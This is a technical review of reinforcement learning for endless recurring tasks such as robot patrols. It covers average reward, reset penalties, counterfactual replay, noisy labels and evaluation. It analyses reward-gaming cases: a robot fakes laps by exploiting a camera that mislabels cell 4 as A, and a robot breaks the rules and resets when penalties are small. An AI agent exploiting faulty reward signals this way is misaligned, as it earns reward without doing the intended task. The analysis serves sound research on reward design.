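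Fixed settings can still work well on particular tasks. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, Bozkurt and colleagues trained a simulated nursery robot to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger. The robot also had to avoid a danger zone, and to notify an adult if the baby woke up. Its moves went sideways a fifth of the time. The product had 940 states, and after 100,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, the learned policy reached the baby from the charger with probability 1. The paper doesn't compare the method with any other on this task.

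### Environments where the robot can recover

Limit-average reward becomes safe again if the robot can recover from every mistake. A decision process is communicating if every state can be reached from every other under some policy. The fork is not communicating, because the closet has no exit.

Suppose we now add doors from the closet and the annex back to the fork. A robot that falls into the closet can try the right door again, and it reaches the annex after two attempts on average. It then completes a lap every 2 steps with probability 1. The failed attempts take only finitely many steps, so its average is 0.5. The policy with the higher average is therefore now also a correct one.

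The same reasoning applies to every absolute liveness property, meaning one that still holds when any beginning is added. Kazemi and colleagues show that in a communicating process, the best probability of satisfying such a property is either 0 or 1. If success is possible, the product contains a group of states where the agent can stay and keep taking accepting transitions. The agent can reach this group from anywhere, so it eventually gets there with probability 1.

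This strong assumption rules out the chute into the closet, the dangling wire that can disable the office robot, and any breakdown that nobody repairs. For fairness properties such as the patrol, Kazemi and colleagues relax it slightly, to *weakly communicating* processes. These may also contain states that the robot must eventually leave for good, such as a loading dock with a one-way ramp into the building.

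### A reset that the agent can choose

Even when the environment is communicating, its product with an automaton may not be. Suppose the building has a patch of wet floor, and the robot must keep patrolling and eventually stop crossing it:

FG ¬wet ∧ GF A ∧ GF B ∧ GF C.

Because of the FG part, the automaton can't be deterministic. It includes a guess that the last crossing is over, and the agent chooses when to make that guess. From then on the automaton counts laps, but if the robot crosses the wet floor again, the automaton enters a failure state and never leaves it. The robot can still walk anywhere but can never earn another reward. A learning agent explores partly at random, so it will make this mistake sooner or later.

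Kazemi and colleagues add an action that returns the automaton to its start state from any other state and leaves the robot where it is. The reward is 1 for an accepting transition, a negative number c for a reset, and 0 for everything else.

This reset differs from re-arming, which happens automatically and without penalty when a lap is complete, and from an episode reset, which moves the robot.

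| Event | Trigger | What returns to its start | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-arming | the robot completes a lap | the reward machine | 1 |
| Chosen reset | the agent selects the reset action | the automaton | c (negative) |
| Episode reset | the training program ends an episode | the robot and the machine | none |

With the reset action, the agent can get from any pair ⟨s, q⟩ of the product to any other pair ⟨s′, q′⟩:

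1. It moves the robot from s to its original starting location s₀. This is possible because the environment is communicating. The automaton may end up in any state.
2. It selects the reset, which puts the automaton in its start state q₀.
3. It goes from ⟨s₀, q₀⟩ to ⟨s′, q′⟩. This is possible because the product includes only pairs that the agent can reach from the start.

The reset also preserves the meaning of the formula, as long as the agent uses it only finitely often. If the automaton accepts the part of the run after the last reset, the whole run also satisfies the formula, because the formula is absolutely live.

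### How large the penalty must be

If the penalty for a reset is too small, the agent can get more reward by breaking the rules and resetting. Suppose the robot can ride a cart that completes a lap in 2 steps, but the cart needs recharging after 50 laps, and the charger stands on the wet floor. On foot, a lap takes 10 steps and the robot stays dry. A robot that always uses the cart earns 50 rewards in 100 steps, then spends one step at the charger and one on a reset with reward c, so it averages (50 + c)/102 per step. With c = −1 this is 0.48, compared with 0.1 on foot, even though the robot returns to the wet floor forever. Walking is better only if the penalty is at least 40. If the cart could run for 500 laps, the penalty would have to be about 400.

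Kazemi and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty always exists. Their proof considers policies that choose one action for each pair in the product. There are finitely many of these, so there is a smallest long-run frequency p_min of resets among those that keep resetting forever. Take c below −1/p_min. A policy that resets with frequency p ≥ p_min and takes accepting transitions with frequency q then averages

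pc + q ≤ pc + (1 − p) < −1 + (1 − p) = −p.

This is negative, and an agent can get at least 0 by never resetting, so an optimal policy eventually stops resetting. If its average is positive, every group of states it can end up in must have that same average, because otherwise the agent could improve by moving from a worse group to a better one. Each group therefore contains an accepting transition, and the run satisfies the formula with probability 1. If the best average is 0, no policy can satisfy the formula, so all policies are equally good.

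Like ζ and γ, the penalty depends on the unknown environment, in this case through p_min. The proof also doesn't cover policies with unlimited memory, which can reset less and less often. For the formula "the lamp eventually stays on", an agent could leave the lamp on for one step, switch it off, reset, leave it on for two steps, and so on. Its average reward tends to 1, as it would if the lamp stayed on, but the lamp goes off infinitely often, which violates the formula. A standard Q-learning agent can't do this, because it learns a single preferred action for each pair.

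The designer can speed up learning by making some resets automatic. When the automaton enters a state from which it can never accept, such as the failure state, the program immediately returns it to the start and applies the penalty. This saves the agent from exploring states where it can't earn any reward.

### Learning an average

Q-learning needs a small change to work without a discount factor. Differential Q-learning, which Kazemi and colleagues take from earlier work by Wan, Naik and others, keeps an estimate r̄ of the best achievable average reward along with its table of action values. After a step from s to s′ with action a and reward r, it computes the error

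δ = r − r̄ + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum is over the next action a′. It then adds αδ to Q(s, a) and ηαδ to r̄, where α is a step size and η a positive constant. The values measure how much better or worse an action is than the long-run average.

On the patrol, r̄ converges to 0.1. Each clockwise step that earns nothing falls 0.1 short of the average, so the value of the next pair must be 0.1 higher. The value rises from h at the start of the lap to h + 0.9 just before the last step. The constant h is arbitrary because only differences between values matter. A step in the wrong direction wastes two steps and so loses 0.2.

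On the ring of 100 cells, the average reward is 0.01 per step, and a wrong step anywhere on the lap loses 0.02. With a discount factor of 0.9, a wrong step at the start of the lap loses about 0.000006, which a learner could hardly detect. Average reward doesn't make the first lap easier to find, though, since the agent still earns nothing until it completes that lap.

The estimate r̄ converges to the true optimum if the process is communicating, the values are unique up to a constant, the step sizes shrink suitably, and the agent keeps updating every pair. The ratio of updates between the most and least frequently updated pairs must also stay bounded.

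### Experiments without episode resets

Kazemi and colleagues tested the method on ten communicating processes with 4 to 2,592 states. They compared it with the sink and state-dependent discounting, both of which used ordinary Q-learning.

In the first test, each agent learned from one continuous run. Each method trained on each process with 200 random combinations of settings, for 10 million steps per combination. On many processes, neither of the older methods found, with any combination, a policy that had any chance of satisfying the formula. The average-reward method found a policy that satisfied it with probability 1 on every process with at least one combination, though other combinations failed.

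In the second test, the older methods could restart in episodes, while the average-reward agent still learned without resets. The researchers tuned all the settings by hand. The table gives learning times in seconds, averaged over five runs, for half of the processes.

| Process | Pairs in the product | Average reward | Sink | State-dependent discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
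| windyStoch | 390 | 2.97 | 3.91 | 2.53 |
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

Each method was fastest on three of the ten processes, and they tied on one. Average reward was slowest on the two largest products. A reset cost of 1 was enough for eight of the processes, but doublegrid used 2 and adverse used 150.

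Kazemi and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that average reward suits continuing tasks better than discounting. In the first test, however, only the average-reward agent had the reset action, so the others could get stuck after a wrong guess in the automaton. Testing a discounted agent with the same reset action would have separated the effect of the reset from the effect of using average reward.

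They also argue that discounting fits poorly with neural networks. A network can't represent every policy, and under discounting the best policy it can represent may depend on the starting state. But their experiments use tables, and they leave neural networks to future work.

### Adding a second reward

A patrol robot may have other work to do. Under a lexicographic objective, the agent must maximise the probability of satisfying the formula and may use a second reward only to choose among the policies that achieve that maximum.

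Maximising average reward while requiring the formula to hold can leave no best policy with finite memory. In an example from Kazemi and colleagues, the agent must satisfy GF a, where a labels the second of two states. It earns 1 for each step it stays in the first state and nothing for moving between the two. An agent that repeatedly stays for k steps and then makes the two-step trip to the second state and back averages k/(k + 2), which can always be improved by increasing k.

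| Steps of work between trips (k) | Average second reward |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 |
| 98 | 0.98 |
| 198 | 0.99 |

Every finite k satisfies the formula, and a larger k always earns more. A policy with finite memory that satisfies GF a with probability 1 must spend some positive fraction f of its time at A, so it earns at most 1 − f. Only a policy that makes k grow forever reaches an average of exactly 1, and it needs unlimited memory to track k.

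In practice, a designer can settle for a policy that comes within some small ε of the optimum. To find one, Kazemi and colleagues build a reward machine with two layers:

- In the first layer, the agent collects the second reward as usual. At each step, with a small probability β, the machine moves it to the second layer.
- In the second layer, every step earns less than the worst step in the first. The agent gets back by taking an accepting transition.
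- For a large penalty, the agent can also return the automaton to its start state or leave the second layer early. These two resets keep the product communicating.

At random steps, the agent must therefore show that it can still make progress on the formula. In the workshop, the robot works for 1/β steps on average between trips, so its average reward is 1/(1 + 2β), or 0.98 for β = 0.01. For any ε, a small enough β and a large enough penalty give a policy that satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability and comes within ε of the best second reward. On seven small test problems, the agents satisfied the formula with probability 1. Their average reward was 0.999 on the workshop problem, where the optimum is 1, and between −0.100 and 0.004 on the others, where the optimum is 0.

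Kazemi and colleagues also state that lowering β towards zero while the learned policy runs makes the policy exactly optimal. This condition is too weak. If β is 1/(i + 1)² at step i, the expected number of calls is finite, so with probability 1 the robot eventually stops visiting A. In half of all runs, the machine makes no calls. A slower schedule such as 1/(i + 1) avoids this because its sum is infinite, so the calls never stop.

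### Omega-regular reward machines

The second reward can be discounted instead. In 2023, Hahn and colleagues introduced omega-regular reward machines, which are reward machines with some transitions marked as accepting. The agent first maximises the probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often, then the discounted reward. In their office patrol example, marking the end of each round as accepting makes the robot avoid the dangling wire, no matter how much faster the risky route is.

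The rewards can then express preferences that the formula leaves open. For example, a robot may have to deliver mail and coffee in either order, but should preferably fetch the mail first so that the coffee doesn't get cold. Hahn and colleagues also suggest such a machine for the boat race, with points for hitting targets and an accepting condition that requires the boat to finish.

With discounting, an optimal policy may not exist. Suppose an agent chooses at each step between a, which earns 1, and b, which earns 0, and must choose b infinitely often. It can bring its discounted return arbitrarily close to 1/(1 − γ) by delaying the first b, but it can never reach that value.

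For learning, Hahn and colleagues combine the two objectives into a single total reward. The process starts in one copy of the product, where the agent receives its ordinary rewards undiscounted. At each step, the process moves to a second copy with probability 1 − γ. The chance of still being in the first copy after i steps is therefore γⁱ, which has the same effect as discounting. The only reward in the second copy is a large one, f, for reaching the sink, which works as before.

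On the fork, with an ordinary reward of 1 per lap, γ = 0.9 and ζ close to 1, the left door is worth about 0.595 + f and the right door 2.37 + 0.5f, so the left door is worth more when the bonus f is above about 3.6. With γ = 0.99, the discounted reward totals are larger and f must exceed about 31. The required bonus grows with the possible difference in reward and shrinks as the gap between success probabilities widens, so it depends on the environment as well as γ. The nine experiments, all with γ = 0.99, used bonuses between 10 and 500. The researchers checked the learned values against exact ones, which they could compute because they knew the test environments. The office patrol took the longest, at 165 seconds and 350,000 episodes.

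After training, the designer has the agent follow the first copy's policy for a fixed number of steps and then switch permanently to the second copy's policy. The switch barely reduces the total discounted reward because discounting makes late rewards nearly worthless. In the workshop with γ = 0.99, working forever is worth 100, and after 459 steps the remaining work is worth less than 1. The robot can then stop working and visit A for the rest of its life. If the second reward should matter throughout the robot's life, the designer needs to average it instead of discounting it.

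## What agents learn from restarting machines

A restarting machine rewards the agent for each completed cycle, but the agent still has to learn by trial and error how to complete one. The basic method is Q-learning on pairs of environment and machine states. It is slow because each step updates the estimate for only one pair.

### Replaying each step from every machine state

Toro Icarte and colleagues speed up learning with counterfactual experiences for reward machines, or CRM. The program has each step's label and the machine's whole table, so it can calculate what would have happened if the machine had been in any other state. It does this after every step and updates one estimate per machine state.

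This example uses the lenient patrol machine with γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5, so each update moves an estimate halfway to its target. All estimates start at 0. The robot steps anticlockwise from A to cell 9, then clockwise back to A. It has not been to B, so the machine stays in wait-B. The table shows the updates for the step back to A.

| Machine state | Next machine state | Reward | Target | New estimate |
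|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait-B (actual) | wait-B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| wait-C (replayed) | wait-C | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| wait-A (replayed) | wait-B | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 0.5 |

Ordinary Q-learning makes only the wait-B update and learns nothing from this step. With CRM, the agent learns that the step is worth taking when the machine is waiting for A. If the robot later moves clockwise from cell 8 to cell 9, in any machine state, the estimate for that move in wait-A rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Similarly, a robot that passes over B while the machine is waiting for C improves its estimate of how to reach B when the machine is waiting for B.

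The coin-tossing robot needed 58 steps on average to earn its first lap reward. With CRM, a reward enters the table the first time the robot returns to A, after 10 steps on average. On the ring of 100 cells, the averages are 5,800 steps without CRM and 100 with it. With CRM, it also matters more which subgoal closes the lap. If the machine gave its reward at C instead of A, the first reward would enter the table after 25 steps on average on the small ring and 2,500 on the large one.

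Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with CRM converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every pair. The machine state doesn't affect how the robot moves, so replayed steps have the same probabilities as real ones. CRM requires an off-policy learning method, one that can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. It also takes more computation because each step requires one update per machine state, which means 3 updates for the lenient patrol machine and 1,023 for an any-order machine with ten subgoals.

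### Laps by a simulated runner

In an early demonstration on a recurring task, Toro Icarte and colleagues trained the two-legged runner, which earns a reward of 1,000 for each lap between points A and B in episodes of 1,000 steps. The agent sets the force on six joints, so it has infinitely many possible actions and cannot store their values in a table. The researchers instead used DDPG, in which one neural network chooses the forces and another estimates their value.

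| Method | Laps per episode at the end of training |
|---|---|
| DDPG with CRM | about 9 |
| Hierarchical method | about 6 |
| DDPG alone | no better than random after 30 million steps |

The lap counts are averages over 20 runs. The 30 million steps took more than three days of computation.

Without CRM, the runner has to reach one point, turn round and get back to the other before it earns a reward. Until then, its only feedback is a small penalty for using force, which favours standing still. With CRM, if the runner happens to reach A while trying to reach B, that step is also replayed as if A had been the next point to reach.

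CRM helped much less when the same runner had to go straight from A to a distant point F, with a reward only at F. Passing the points in between earned nothing in any machine state, so replaying those steps added no rewards. Some CRM runs reached F in 120 steps, but CRM was unreliable. The hierarchical method did best, reaching F in under 90 steps.

### Why the hierarchical learner overshoots

The hierarchical method trains a separate policy for each transition of the reward machine, and a higher-level policy chooses among them. Each lower-level policy gets a bonus when its transition happens. Its task then ends, so later events don't affect its reward.

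The runner therefore learned to reach A or B at full speed, so it kept going for a few steps before it could turn round. With CRM, the value of arriving at A includes the value of the next leg, so the runner learned to slow down before the turn.

The same fault can end the patrol. In the corridor where a chute at cell 8 drops the robot into a closet at A, the chute gets the robot from C to A in 4 steps instead of 5, so a lower-level policy trained to reach A quickly would take it. The restarting machine rewards later laps, but the lower-level policy does not receive those rewards. The hierarchical method is safer when the quickest way to reach each subgoal is also a good start for the next leg, as in the plain corridor.

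### The office patrol

One of the four tasks in the office gridworld is a patrol task, but it is unclear whether it recurs in the experiments. The 2018 paper's introductory example loops, but Toro Icarte and colleagues describe the experimental task in their supplement only as "patrol locations A, B, C, and D, without breaking any decoration" and define the machine in separate code files. The description fits both a machine that restarts after D and one that ends the episode there.

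In the later experiments, the agent moved to the next of the four tasks after each episode. Over 60 trials, CRM quickly learned to perform all four optimally, well ahead of ordinary Q-learning. The hierarchical method learned faster at first but settled on worse policies. The scores average the reward per step over the patrol and three deliveries, with no separate count of laps, so they are weak evidence about recurring tasks even if the patrol machine does loop.

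### Learning laps from recorded data

Loop, the task with the red, green and blue triangles on a grid, is the only recurring task in RM-VLM. In the main experiment, Parac, Ardon and colleagues trained agents on 1,000 recorded episodes, without letting them act in the grid during training. A scripted agent made the recordings by following the machine for one of four tasks, chosen at random for each episode. The scripted agent stepped towards the next useful object 70 percent of the time and otherwise moved at random.

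The score for Loop is the number of completed cycles per episode divided by the number for a reference agent that learned from perfect labels. The scores are averages over five training runs, each tested on 200 new episodes.

| Method | Relative number of cycles |
|---|---|
| Reward machine with labels from a vision-language model | 1.00 |
| Imitation of the recorded behaviour | 0.34 |
| Reward from the model's estimate of overall progress | 0.21 |
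| Reward when the model judges the whole task complete | 0.09 |

Both methods that asked the model about the whole task did worse than imitation. Asking whether a task is complete makes little sense when the task never ends.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of restarting. The successful agents used an expert-written machine and received an estimate of its state as input, while the others had to remember their progress with a recurrent neural network. An agent with the same machine, modified to stop after one cycle, would have been a more direct comparison. The score also does not show the number of laps. A score of 1.00 means the agent matched the reference agent, which may have taken a slow route.

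Parac, Ardon and colleagues also trained agents from scratch in the grid for 10 million steps. Agents using labels from the vision-language model matched those using true labels on all four tasks, including Loop.

### One subgoal at a time

The agents described so far learn one fixed task, or a few. SpecRLBench tests whether an agent can follow formulas that it did not see in training. Guo and colleagues compare three methods on recurring formulas, and the main difference is in how each one presents the task to its policy:

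- GenZ-LTL, which the same researchers introduced in 2025, gives the policy only the current subgoal, including what to avoid on the way.
- DeepLTL gives the policy a representation of a whole sequence of subgoals.
- GCRL-LTL uses a heuristic search through the automaton to choose a sequence of subgoals.

In training, the agents earn 1 for reaching a target and −1 for entering a forbidden region, but nothing for completing a lap. They make laps because the automaton for a recurring formula has a cycle, so the program gives the policy the first subgoal again after the last one.

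The table shows average visits to accepting states and, in brackets, the share of runs that entered a forbidden region. The letter task has five places to visit, and the other tasks have two. Each figure covers five training runs, with 100 test episodes per run.

| Recurring task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters on a grid | 2.2 (56%) | 13.0 (37%) | 49.5 (3%) |
| Robot among coloured zones | 30.3 (46%) | 44.6 (34%) | 54.9 (4%) |
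| Robot arm | 9.6 (25%) | 8.4 (6%) | 12.0 (0%) |

GenZ-LTL made the most visits and the fewest violations on all three tasks. Guo and colleagues attribute its low violation rate to its explicit modeling of safety constraints, whereas the other two methods rely on a threshold that is hard to set. GenZ-LTL also had the highest success rate on unfamiliar tasks that end. It succeeded in 94 percent of runs with letters, 96 percent with zones and nearly 100 percent with the arm, compared with 70, 71 and 95 percent for DeepLTL.

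The visit counts leave out every run with a violation. On the arm task, GCRL-LTL averages 9.6 visits and DeepLTL averages 8.4. If runs with violations counted as zero, the averages would be about 7.2 and 7.9, putting DeepLTL ahead.

The length of the runs is also unclear, so the counts cannot be converted into laps per step. The stated limit for the zone environment is 1,000 steps, but GenZ-LTL averaged 8,042 visits to accepting states on a task that requires the robot to stay in one zone. A run can make at most one such visit per step, so these runs must have lasted much longer than the limit.

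Like the hierarchical learner, a policy that receives only the current subgoal cannot prepare for the next one. These environments are unlikely to reveal this weakness, since an agent can normally leave any region it is allowed to enter. A corridor with a chute that the agent cannot climb back up would be a harder test.

Guo and colleagues also ran the trained policies on pairs of robots that repeatedly had to be in two different zones at the same time. GenZ-LTL averaged 14.3 visits, GCRL-LTL 8.3 and DeepLTL 4.8. A central coordinator tracked the formula, but the robots could not tell each other to wait. Guo and colleagues say some tasks would need such communication.

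### Restarts between episodes

The algorithms of Toro Icarte and colleagues restart the machine and the environment together at the start of every episode. With a physical robot, a designer might restart only the machine, to avoid carrying the robot back to A.

Suppose the clockwise robot trains in episodes of 15 steps. It starts at A, earns a reward at step 10 and finishes the first episode at C. The machine then returns to wait-B, which cancels the half-finished lap, and the robot earns its next reward on the last step of the second episode. It has completed three laps in 30 steps but received only two rewards. With episodes of 10 steps, a clockwise robot that starts at C never receives a reward, because the machine restarts every time the robot gets back to C.

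The lost rewards make the robot's score misleading, but they need not damage what it learns. Learning suffers if the program restarts the machine before updating the estimate for the last step. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is worth 1.007 at C when A is due, but only 0.434 at C when B is due. Using the second value would teach the robot that reaching C is worth less than half its true value. The program should finish the update with the old machine state and then restart the machine. Restarting only the machine is then harmless, and it gives the robot practice in unusual situations.

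Restarting only the environment causes the opposite problem. If an episode ends at C and someone carries the robot to A while the reward machine stays in wait-A, the robot can collect the lap reward by stepping away from A and back, without making the trip from C.

### Episodes shorter than a lap

On the ring of 100 cells, a 60-step episode that starts at A is too short for a lap, so ordinary Q-learning would never receive a reward, however many episodes it ran.

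CRM can still learn the whole lap. Every cell is within 50 steps of A, so with enough exploration the robot tries both directions in every cell, and the program replays each move as if the machine were in each of its three states. The value of reaching A then spreads back to C, and then to B. This works only if the program treats the end of an episode as an interruption and keeps its estimate of later rewards.

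Training one subgoal at a time also avoids the problem, because each episode only needs to be long enough for the robot to reach the next subgoal. With either method, the robot might not complete a full lap until after training, so the designer should test it in longer runs before relying on it.

### Labels that close laps that never happened

A reward machine gives rewards based on labels, which can be wrong. Suppose the patrol robot's camera always mistakes cell 4, next to C, for A. The robot can go from B to C in 4 steps, step back to cell 4 to complete the lap, and return to B in 3 more. It never visits A, yet it earns a reward every 8 steps, compared with every 10 on the real patrol.

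If the camera makes no mistake on the first visit, the robot can step between C and cell 4 until the camera makes one. This false patrol earns more than the real one whenever the camera is wrong on more than half of the visits. In a task that ends, the mistake would give one undeserved reward, but a restarting machine gives one on every false lap.

An agent gains less by exploiting false labels when they are equally likely everywhere. If each label appeared falsely on 2 percent of steps, a robot that visited nothing would earn a reward about every 150 steps, so patrolling would still earn far more.

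One way to handle such errors is to keep a probability for each machine state instead of assuming that every label is correct. Parac, Ardon and colleagues update these probabilities, which they call a belief, after each label. The agent's reward is the change in the total reward that the machine is expected to have given so far. Suppose the machine is certainly in wait-A, the robot is at A on a tenth of all steps, and the detector reports A on 90 percent of steps when the robot is there and on 5 percent when it isn't. Considering that label alone, a report of A is correct with probability

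(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 2/3,

so the agent receives 2/3 of the lap reward.

The agent's belief is more accurate when it takes into account which labels occur together. In an example from Parac, Ardon and colleagues, every object has a colour and a shape. If the detector reports "red" without any shape, the probability that the agent has reached a red object is only about 6 percent, compared with 84 percent if it reports "red" and "circle".

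The belief calculation assumes the same error rates everywhere, so it doesn't correct for the camera mistaking cell 4 for A. A real visit to A and a false one produce the same report and earn the same partial reward, so the false patrol keeps its advantage. The designer would need to measure errors by location or check the robot's position with a second sensor.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues also tested the belief by flipping correct labels at random. The table gives results for a task that ends once the agent has visited six objects in an order determined by colour.

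| Labels flipped | Episodes with a wrong machine state if the agent trusts every label | Success when trusting every label | Success with the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 2% | 46% | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 75% | 0.16 | 0.52 |

This test was not run on Loop. With labels from the vision-language model, all the tracking methods scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on Loop, but the labels in that grid were almost perfect. In the robot-arm environment, only 56 percent of the model's "drawer open" reports were correct, so a recurring task there would be a much better test.

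Over an endless run, random labeling errors do more harm if the machine has a permanent failure state. In a lenient machine, a false label might cause the robot to skip a location on one lap, but later correct labels bring the machine's state back in line with the robot's actual progress. A machine with a permanent failure state cannot recover once a false label sends it there. If a forbidden label appears falsely on one step in a thousand, the machine will fail after 1,000 steps on average, even if the robot never makes a mistake.

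### Learning the machine from noisy labels

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have noisy labels and start without a machine. Its method, Prob-IRM, searches for a simple machine that explains the histories the agent has collected, with a penalty for each history it fails to explain. It searches again whenever the agent produces a history that the current machine probably gets wrong. According to the abstract, agents trained this way performed about as well as those with handcrafted machines, and better than recurrent networks.

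The method's definitions suit tasks that end. The machine must finish in its accepting state after a successful history, in its rejecting state after a dead end, and in neither after an incomplete history. In an endless patrol without failures, every history is incomplete, so a machine that never leaves its start state would fit all of them. A designer could instead mark the end of each lap as a success, learn a machine for one lap, and redirect its last transition to the start, but someone would still have to recognise when a lap is complete.

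### What to measure

Laps per step is the natural main score because, unlike a raw count, it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. The evaluator should calculate it from the robot's true positions, since false labels can inflate the machine's own count. Similarly, in Parac, Ardon and colleagues' tests with flipped labels, the agent acts on noisy labels but the true machine state determines success.

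The average alone can hide long gaps between visits to a location, so the evaluator should also report the longest gap for each location. Suppose four robots were trained in episodes of 1,000 steps, and each is now tested in one run of 10,000 steps.

| Behaviour in the test | Laps per step, first 1,000 steps | Laps per step, all 10,000 steps | Longest gap at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols clockwise throughout | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
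| Patrols for 1,000 steps, then shuttles between A and B | 0.1 | 0.01 | 9,005 |
| Takes 20 steps over every lap | 0.05 | 0.05 | 20 |
| Shuttles between A and B for 500 steps, patrols for 500, and repeats | 0.05 | 0.05 | 510 |

A test as long as a training episode would not distinguish the robot that stops after 1,000 steps from the one that keeps patrolling. The longest gap must include the unfinished wait at the end of the run, because otherwise it would be only 10 for the robot that stops.

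Evaluators should keep runs with violations or breakdowns in the averages and separately report how often they occur. Detecting rare failures also requires long tests. If a robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting stuck on each lap, an evaluator needs about 3,000 laps to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it happen.

A short test is enough in the special case where each move has only one possible outcome and the robot's choice depends only on its cell and the machine state. Once the robot has gone from A in wait-B round the corridor and back to A in wait-B, it must repeat the same lap forever. A label sequence alone could never prove this, but the evaluator also knows that the complete state has recurred.

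That kind of proof doesn't work for the simulated runner, because its joint positions and speeds may never repeat exactly. It ran its nine laps within the 1,000-step limit, so we don't know whether it would keep going. A policy that uses a step counter or a recurrent network can also behave differently on its hundredth lap than on its first. Tests of these agents should run well past the training horizon, as Shah and colleagues' tests of CyclER did.
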